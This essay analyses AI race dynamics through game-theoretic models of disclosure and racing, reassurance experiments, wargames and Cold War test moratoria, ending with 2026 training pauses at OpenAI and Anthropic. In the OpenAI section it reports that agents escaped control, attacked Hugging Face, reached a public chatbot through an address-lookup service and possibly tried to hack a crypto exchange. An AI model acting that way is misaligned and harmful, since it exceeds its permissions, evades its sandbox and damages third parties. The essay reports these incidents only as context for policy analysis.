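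The result depends on *µ* because the two kinds of race are dangerous for different reasons. When capabilities are secret, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take large risks if their capabilities are close. Both dangers become rarer as *µ* grows, but the risk falls faster when capabilities are secret. Raising *µ* from 10 to 20 cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are secret, but only to about half if they are public.

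The effect of disclosure also depends on enmity. By the formulas above, disclosure makes a two-team race safer when *µ* is below about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, or below about 2.2 at an enmity of 0.25. At an enmity of 1, it never does. Disclosure therefore looks most helpful when rivals do not much mind losing to each other and a careless team could easily beat a capable one.

What competitors know matters less when there are more of them. With five teams and the settings in the first row, the three risks become 60%, 67% and 67%. Adding three teams makes the race far more dangerous whatever the teams know, and disclosure makes almost no difference.

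### When a small advantage does not settle the race

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues think real research involves more luck. They keep the rest of the two-team model, but let the lower-scoring team win some of the time:

probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At a decisiveness of 0, each developer is equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 20. The original model is the limit as decisiveness goes to infinity.

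Luck matters most when two teams discover that they are exactly level. Each then wins half the time, so a small cut in safety costs a team half the amount of the cut. The cut raises its chance of winning by *m* ÷ 4 times that amount, and each extra win is again worth *s* × *e*. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives

safety level of two equal teams = 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 0.9, equal teams choose a safety level of 0.11 if decisiveness is 20 and 0.44 if it is 5. If decisiveness is about 2 or less, they take every precaution, because carelessness would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk.

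The next table shows the chance of disaster when both teams know the gap. The values come from solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues for three gaps, again with an enmity of 0.9.

| Gap in capability | Higher score always wins | Decisiveness of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

Luck makes the close race much less dangerous, but it makes the uneven race slightly more dangerous because the weaker team, which takes fewer precautions, sometimes wins.

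After disclosure, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. In a very decisive race, the second effect can be larger because evenly matched teams give up nearly all their precautions. As decisiveness falls, these teams quickly become more careful. Teams that don't know the gap respond less to the fall, because each has to allow for many possible rivals, most of whom are not close enough for a small cut in safety to matter. Disclosure therefore makes the race safer below some level of decisiveness.

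In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and *µ* is 1.44, the race is safer with public capabilities if decisiveness is below 6, but above 6 it is safer if each team knows only its own capability. At a decisiveness of 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If decisiveness is close to zero, both teams take every precaution whatever they know.

The harm from disclosure does not keep growing as the race becomes more decisive, though. In this example, disclosure does harm in fairly decisive races, but if the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with or without it, for the same enmity and *µ*. Disclosure does clear harm in that case only if *µ* is larger, as in the first two rows of the earlier table.

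### How decisive the AI race is

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology extends a known approach. They therefore favour public knowledge early in a race and private knowledge near the end.

Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more confident that a bomb would work. American spending on the project then rose to 0.4% of national income in 1944, and the Americans went ahead with the first test even though some scientists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December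 1941, which could explain the hurry without any change in decisiveness.

In 2023 the paper warned against AI hype and cited experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. By 2026 the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow by itself, the race will become more decisive. It had not clearly done so by the autumn of 2026, when the lead kept passing between companies. If both claims are right, it is safer for companies to start disclosing their progress now than when one of them is about to automate its research.

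Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer a historical case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap with public or private capabilities.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities public | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most countries stayed out of the race | Space race: the United States hurried after Sputnik |
| Capabilities private | Missile race of the 1950s: rapid American build-up | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: no race followed |

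President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which led him to speed it up. An American launch failed that December, and another put a satellite into orbit in January. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret, so no rival hurried to catch up as it completed its first in 1979 and five more by 1990.

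These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it well, because there is only one for each combination and the danger ranges from a failed launch to an arms build-up. South Africa is also a strange example of a narrow gap, since it was far behind both superpowers. The missile race fits the model worst, because the Americans believed they were behind when they were ahead, and the model allows teams to be ignorant of a rival's capability but not misled about it.

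### What both models leave out

A company that wanted its rivals to relax would have reason to exaggerate its lead, so the rivals would ignore any figure they could not check. The models avoid this problem by assuming that everyone sees everyone's true capability, so their results apply to verified disclosure, not to unverified announcements.

Both models also assume that a team with no information about its rival thinks every capability from 0 to *µ* is equally likely. The leading AI companies know more than that, because they can test each other's released models. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to suspect that they were close without seeing each other's internal models. Disclosure may change little if it only confirms a narrow gap, but it could still let the leader relax if the gap turns out to be unexpectedly wide. The models may therefore exaggerate the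 harm from disclosure between companies that already expect a close race.

In the versions described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a team that comes second may have run dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and the weaker team's carelessness matters more.

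The models' most important omission is that they don't let the teams make agreements. If two evenly matched teams could both promise complete safety, each would still win half the time, without the risk. Knowing that they were evenly matched might even help them agree to equal terms. In the models, that knowledge can only affect how hard the teams compete, so it does harm that an agreement could prevent.

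*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model an agreement in which the teams promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The agreement makes winning worth less compared with losing, which has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity.

Suppose enmity is 1, *µ* is 2, the winner gives away half its prize, and the teams value each unit given away at 60% of a unit they keep. Effective enmity then falls to about 0.63, and the risk with public capabilities falls from 42% to 28%. Each team's average result rises from 0.29 to 0.40 because the lower risk more than makes up for the donations.

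Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities. With the numbers above, the one large exception is a leader that discovers it is more than 0.8 ahead, a gap that occurs in 36% of races. Such a leader would do better without the agreement, but it can already be almost completely safe, so the world loses little if it withdraws.

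### Whether a leader should reveal its lead

In the first numerical example, with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, the stronger team wins whether or not the capabilities are public. Its average payoff equals its safety level, so whatever benefits that team also benefits the world. Disclosure helps both if the stronger team is more than twice as capable as its rival and harms both otherwise.

The leader has to know the gap to tell which case it is in. If neither side knows the other's capability and the leader's own is 1.8, it will choose a safety level of 0.9. If both sides learned each other's capability and the leader turned out to be ahead, its safety level would average 0.72. A strong leader in this example should therefore not disclose its capability unless it has other evidence that its rival is weak. Disclosure could be the better choice in a less decisive race, or against a rival the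 leader dislikes less.

If a leader reveals its position only when it is far ahead, rivals who know this will take silence as a sign that they are close, and race harder. Neither model covers this kind of selective disclosure, or a leader that reveals its own position without learning its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the information conditions as given and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work. The models are therefore a better guide to whether a whole industry should disclose than to whether one company should.

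### What changes when companies can keep watching

AI companies can change their speed from month to month in response to what they see. When teams choose only once, they can use information about rivals only to judge how hard they have to compete. When the race continues, regular disclosure can also expose cheating in time for the others to react, as in a self-enforcing agreement. Neither model can be used to estimate how much this would help or how often companies would have to disclose their progress.

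*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a continuing race between two firms. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. If the best deployed system gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does.

Each firm sees its rival's model only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys it. Until then, a firm that has promised to go no faster than safety research can race in secret. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for four months, a cheater can build a lead worth two months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but the cheater keeps its lead.

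The firms can tolerate a longer delay in disclosure when the danger is higher. If the danger is low, each firm prefers to race and even immediate disclosure does not help. If it is high enough, pacing can last however long the models stay hidden. In between, pacing works only if the delay is short. Suppose the disaster rate per period is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. With profit and discount rates that Fudenberg and Koh use for another example, pacing is impossible if the disaster rate is below 0.5 and can survive any delay if it is at least 1. Raising the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

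This model supports disclosure before release, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as one way to provide it. But both firms start at the same level and know it, so the model shows how disclosure can preserve an existing balance, but not what happens when a first disclosure reveals that one firm is far ahead or that two are unexpectedly close.

Faster information can also do harm in a continuing race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm can stop development for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. When news is slow, waiting for proof is dangerous, so two willing firms may both stop at once and trust each other. When news is faster, each is tempted to wait until the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news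 is faster still, because a willing rival will soon follow.

In one of their examples, a disaster would come after a year on average if both firms kept going, and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Two willing firms can stop together if news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race until disaster strikes. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Cutting the delay from three years to one could therefore make this race more dangerous, and the firms would have good reason to stop again only if the delay fell to about half a year.

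## How rivals can be expected to react to a slowdown: theory and experiments

A leader that slows down first is taking a risk, because its rival's response depends on why the rival is racing. A rival that fears being left behind may be glad to slow down too, but one that wants to win will see a chance to get ahead.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew this contrast in a 1976 book on how states misread each other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call his two accounts the *spiral model* and the *deterrence model*. In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear and takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility, so restraint can calm them both. In the deterrence model, an aggressor takes restraint for weakness and keeps pushing until it meets resistance. According to the notes, the choice between carrots and sticks is often crucial because one will work and the other will make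 things worse.

### Why fear and ambition look alike

A fearful rival and an ambitious one both buy chips, hide their internal models and release products as fast as they can, so the leader has trouble telling them apart, and its own behaviour makes this harder. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A government that doesn't understand this assumes everyone knows its intentions are peaceful, so it concludes that a rival that arms in response must be aggressive.

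In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning an attack had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. An AI company that considers itself the most responsible developer could easily make the same mistake and assume that a competitor speeding up to catch it has bad intentions, when the competitor may be afraid of it.

Mistaking an aggressive rival for one with limited aims can be worse than the opposite mistake. Partly because of their views about how the First World War began, British leaders in the 1930s tended to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany satisfied with its position, but it helped to destroy Europe.

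A state that can survive being cheated can hold back, see what its rival does and respond later, without deciding in advance which kind of rival it faces. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought that if it did, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". An AI developer with a long lead can likewise risk testing its rival's motives, but recursive self-improvement could shrink its margin of safety by making a lost lead permanent.

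In the worked example, the best length for a slowdown depends heavily on the rival's motives. A leader that thought it was 6 months ahead, with a standard deviation of 3 months, was better off not slowing down at all. If it now sees an even chance that its rival is fearful and will match the slowdown month for month, the best slowdown is about a month. But if an ambitious rival would also speed up by half, the best slowdown falls to about a week.

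### When a gesture is convincing

A leader can try to show that it is not a threat, but a rival should believe the gesture only if an aggressive leader would not make it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses this idea to explain how states that distrust each other can start to cooperate. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

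In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and each chooses each time whether to cooperate. A *benign* player has the payoffs of an assurance game and a *hostile* player those of a prisoner's dilemma, so only the hostile one gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Neither player knows which kind the other is. The first meeting can have lower stakes than the second, which lets the players test each other.

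Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran this game in a laboratory with small cash payoffs. When both rounds have equal stakes, a hostile player gives up 33 cents by cooperating in the first round and gains 67 cents if that fools a benign player into cooperating in the second. Halving the first-round stakes halves the 33-cent loss and leaves the 67-cent gain unchanged.

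Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. A hostile player then expects to gain about 22 cents from pretending, so the first-round stakes have to be at least two-thirds of the second-round stakes to make pretending unprofitable. They must also be low enough for a benign player to take the risk. If *t* is the chance that the other player is benign, and it is below one half, the first-round stakes, as a share of the second-round stakes, have to be between

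2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

| Chance that the other player is benign | Smallest convincing gesture | Largest gesture a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% of the later stakes | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

When trust is low, a smaller gesture is enough to convince the other player, because a hostile player is less likely to find a benign one to exploit. In theory, some gesture will always work, however distrustful the players are. But the range of gestures that work becomes very narrow as trust falls, and players who misjudge it slightly will either convince nobody or not dare to cooperate.

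In the experiment, 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, played 24 to 43 games per session against randomly chosen partners. As Kydd's theory predicts, a cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the first-round stakes were higher. When those stakes were a fifth of the later ones, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves. When they were twice the later ones, benign players made nearly 85%, but they also cooperated less often. Pairs of benign players therefore did best at medium stakes.

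Even then, benign pairs often failed to cooperate. At the stakes that produced the most cooperation, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When the players knew there was a two-in-three chance that the other was benign, the highest rate was 54%, although the theory predicted that all such pairs would cooperate. When the chance was only one in three, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

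Excessive suspicion seems to have been part of the reason. Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when, given how people actually played, they should have cooperated. In one version of the game, cooperating would have earned them 91 cents on average, while refusing earned them 65. Under such conditions, those who refused also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

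Yoder and Haynes note that policymakers might be more rational than students, in which case reassurance would work better than it did in the laboratory. But AI developers, unlike the students, don't know the exact odds that a rival is benign and don't get a truthful report of what that rival has just done.

### What a convincing slowdown would require

A slowdown can reassure rivals only if they can see it. A gap between releases doesn't prove there is one, because a company may be catching up in private, as Google did before Gemini 4 Argon. A real halt in training could look to outsiders like preparation for a surprise.

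A company that slows down also has to give up something that an ambitious company would especially want to keep. Delaying a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, means giving up sales but not necessarily progress. Delaying the training of the next model is more convincing because it does mean giving up progress.

A pause is much less convincing to rivals if the company had another reason to stop, such as a chip shortage, a failed training run to repair or a wish to look responsible before a share sale. Moving chips from training to serving customers for a few months slows research but also brings in money, so rivals might see it as an ordinary business decision. The leader could make such a pause more credible by continuing it after the shortage or the sale ends.

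A slowdown that the leader can reverse within a day gives rivals little reason to relax, while one it can't reverse for a year is more convincing but leaves the leader exposed to a rival that speeds up. Jervis suggests breaking one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can check what the other has done before risking more. He adds that inspections can relieve immediate fears, though even perfect ones can't guarantee that a rival won't become aggressive later.

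For a rough sense of scale, suppose the aim is a joint slowdown of a year and the stakes grow in proportion to its length. With the experiment's payoffs, a company would need an opening gesture of about two and a half to three months if it saw a 10% chance that its rival was benign, and about five to eight months if it saw a 20% chance. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model would fall short of both if it lasted only six weeks. The payoffs in the AI race are certainly different, but the example shows how a sincere gesture can be too small to be convincing.

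Kydd's players also make their first moves at the same time, so each learns something about the other. A leader that slows down alone reveals something about itself but has to wait for its rival's response to learn about the rival. That response is informative only if the rival also gives something up.

### When a rival that is behind takes a gamble

A slowdown can change how carefully a rival works as well as how fast. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between two countries to use a powerful but dangerous technology. Each country gradually learns more about the technology. In every period, a country can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm both countries.

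Enmity runs from 0 to 1, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues. Here, winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing the race is worth the negative of the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, losing is worth −0.5, which is half as bad as a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose that each attempt to use the technology early has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *r* of causing a disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. If the laggard waits, it has a chance *p* of winning safely later. Gambling is better if

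enmity × (1 − *p*) > *r* ÷ (*w* + *r*)

The left side is the expected harm from waiting. The right side is the chance that the gamble ends in disaster, given that it either succeeds or fails for good. The probabilities below are invented.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning by waiting | Each attempt wins | Each attempt causes a disaster | Gambles if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost level | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |
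| Some way behind | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Far behind | 0% | 2% | 10% | 0.83 |

At an enmity of 0.45, only the laggard in the middle row gambles. A laggard that is almost level has a good chance of winning without gambling, and one that is far behind has almost no chance even if it gambles. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. If the laggard catches up, the risk of a shared disaster falls when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is already fairly effective, but rises when enmity is moderate or the technology is too weak.

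Slowing down and letting a rival catch up could therefore make a desperate rival more careful, but it could also draw a rival that had given up back into the race. To predict which would happen, the leader would have to know how far behind the rival is and how hostile it is, and the leader is usually unsure of both.

In the model, the leader sometimes responds to the laggard's desperation by also taking more risks so that it can finish before the laggard causes a disaster. A leader that sees a reckless rival behind it therefore has a reason to hurry, even if it trusts its own judgement about safety.

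Better safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the leader and the laggard both hold off while one is ahead if using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research brings the risk below about 17%, both use it at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements then make the race safer. This complicates Grace's argument that a leader should slow down and share its safety work, because a modest improvement might lead a cautious rival to use the most powerful version.

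In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each country knows exactly how advanced the other is, and both learn at a fixed average rate. The model therefore can't predict whether a rival would speed up when it saw the leader slow down. It is more useful for predicting when that rival would cut corners.

### An experiment on an AI race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an online study in which people took part in a simple version of an AI race. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

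Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned about 2 pence if both chose Safe and 4 pence if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 4.8 pence and the safe one 1.2 pence.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there was a 20% chance that it would end, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied got £1 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

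The table shows what people chose and what two players would have earned on average in a nine-round race if both had always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round two | Earnings if both are always safe | Earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | £1.18 each | £1.22 each |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | £1.18 each | £0.54 each |
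| 90% | 136 | 56% | £1.18 each | £0.14 each |

At the lowest risk level, racing was slightly better for both players than being safe together. At the highest, racing cost them most of their earnings, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize gave them a strong reason to do so, because if one player stayed safe for nine rounds, the other could win the whole £2 with a single unsafe choice, which carried a setback risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous version.

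Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make people act more cautiously, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data.

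The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. In the fullest analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

But some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than copying. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

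The finding in the paper's title, that players chose Unsafe more when they fell behind, is weaker. It is clearest when both players had just chosen Safe. In that situation, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level is estimated to choose it about 57% of the time when a full step behind and 43% when a full step ahead. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round.

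By contrast, the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead than if they were behind. An average over all these situations also shows no clear tendency for players who were behind to take more risks. The data are hard to interpret because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents. A player who was behind had therefore taken fewer risks so far than the opponent, and winners had always taken more risks than the players they beat.

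Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tended to adopt strategies that earned more. When earnings strongly influenced which strategies spread, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was always choosing Unsafe. At 60%, it was starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90%, it was starting with Safe and then copying. The simulation fitted the experiment best when earnings had much less influence and chance had more, so real players were less systematic than these strategies suggest.

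If AI developers copy each other in the same way, a leader's slowdown could lead its rivals to slow down, as the spiral model predicts. But the researchers can't show that one player's restraint caused the other's, because they did not make some opponents slow down and then compare the responses. Participants also saw their opponent's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas companies that cannot see each other's internal models can observe much less of the behavior they might copy. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had it.

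### What happened in simulated AI races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, or as AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

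Theft of model weights or training methods was among the most common events in the games, and players widely used cyberattacks for espionage. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. Teams that agreed to slow down and focus on safety found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The teams usually cooperated only when governments stepped in, for instance by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Without cooperation, races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. If real governments behaved this way, a leader that refused to slow down might be attacked just as it was about to win.

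The deterrence model fits the players' behaviour better than it fits the participants' copying in the laboratory. But the games are weak evidence for how companies would act. The designers built a race into the rules, and partly intended the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players also have little reason to protect a reputation when they know the game will end in a few hours, and the wars they start cause no real deaths.

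The lessons come from the facilitators' memories, which are likely to favour dramatic games over uneventful ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an independent expert question the facilitators in a structured way, but that can't remove the effects of the games' rules or of selective memory. The games are more useful for finding ways a slowdown agreement could fail, such as a stolen model or a secret training run, than for estimating how likely those failures are.

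## How rivals reacted when someone slowed down first

Governments and companies have sometimes held back before their rivals did. These cases are better evidence of how rivals react than laboratory games, because both sides had a great deal to lose. During the Cold War, rivals matched some acts of restraint, ignored others and secretly did the opposite at least once. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work in 2026, but so recently that most of their rivals' response is still to come.

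### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. The Americans and British went ahead with their own tests that summer, and the Soviet Union started again at the end of September. By early November, after talks on a permanent ban had opened in Geneva, all three had stopped.

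This moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Each side could detect large tests in the atmosphere because radioactive debris drifted across borders. Small underground explosions were much harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, and some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of carrying them out. The United States secretly ran dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields. Neither side could reliably tell whether the other was preparing to resume testing.

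At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless Western countries did. France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government later cited the French tests as one reason for resuming its own. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961, tested a bomb on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months.

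The United States held an underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but took until April 1962 to resume tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret while it negotiated, and vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium". Even so, in June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not ban underground tests because the three countries could not agree on how to inspect them.

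An AI company that stops training but continues its research gives rivals the same reason to worry that the Soviet Union gave Kennedy. Even if they can confirm that it has stopped training, they can't tell how quickly it could start again.

### The end of the American biological weapons programme

After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, Soviet officials believed the Americans had only hidden their programme. The Soviet Union could watch much of what followed, as the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and turned part of Fort Detrick, the centre of the programme, into a cancer research laboratory. But a country can make biological weapons in a small building, and early research on them looks much like vaccine research. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that false information from American double agents encouraged the Soviet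 belief.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that secretly developed them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, twenty years after Nixon's decision.

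The United States also gave up fairly little with its gesture, since Nixon's advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. By Kydd's reasoning, such a small sacrifice should convince few suspicious rivals. But a larger one might not have worked either, because Soviet biologists wanted the programme for the money and modern laboratories it brought them.

### The withdrawals of 1991

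On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground missiles, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He did not wait for a treaty, but he telephoned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, beforehand and publicly invited him to respond. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

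Neither side had inspectors to count the other's small warheads, and satellites could not count them. But the two governments trusted each other more than they had in 1961, and they already inspected each other's bases under a treaty on medium-range missiles. Both also feared that a collapsing Soviet Union, where hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, might lose control of thousands of warheads scattered across its republics. Gorbachev would have had good reason to gather them up even if Bush had done nothing.

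Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons, but the lack of inspections mattered later, when the American government accused Russia of failing to keep all its promises.

A few years earlier, Gorbachev had been the one to hold back first. He stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. The Reagan administration wanted to keep developing weapons and said it could not verify a ban. Gorbachev thus made one such offer and received another within six years, and the other side matched the restraint only when it had its own reasons to want it.

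In all these cases, a superpower that misjudged its rival still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But if a leading AI developer slowed down and found out twenty years later that its rival never had, it might never regain its lead.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and September

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered a swarm of its agents attacking Hugging Face and shut the swarm down. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also mentions signs that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's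 safety policy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer but continued with smaller ones.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development for safety reasons. But OpenAI's policy required a pause at the Critical level, and its test environments clearly needed repair. A rival could therefore see the pause as required and learn little from it about whether OpenAI would give up a lead by choice.

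The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an agent that should have had no internet access used a service for looking up website addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again stopped training its most advanced models and would not resume until it had closed the gap and tested its defences by attacking them. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, in a statement that KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes.

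A rival would have had trouble matching these pauses. OpenAI told Axios on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but it did not announce the two-week halt until 18 August, when it was over. In October, rivals could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused when it had resumed work.

OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company of its size.

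The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped, OpenAI would have missed out on about 1 point on Epoch's index at the long-run pace, or about 2 points at double that pace. The actual loss was probably smaller, because much of its research continued. Scores on the index can shift by more than that after a release, so a rival could not have confirmed the pauses from OpenAI's public results.

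Outsiders could verify the accidents more easily than the pauses. One accident had affected Hugging Face, and the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. But when an agent stops appearing on the internet, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has stopped training it or only contained it properly.

### Anthropic's delay

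Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. This makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's intentions.

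*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" to help improve the next one. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that Anthropic can still use the model for safety research during the wait.

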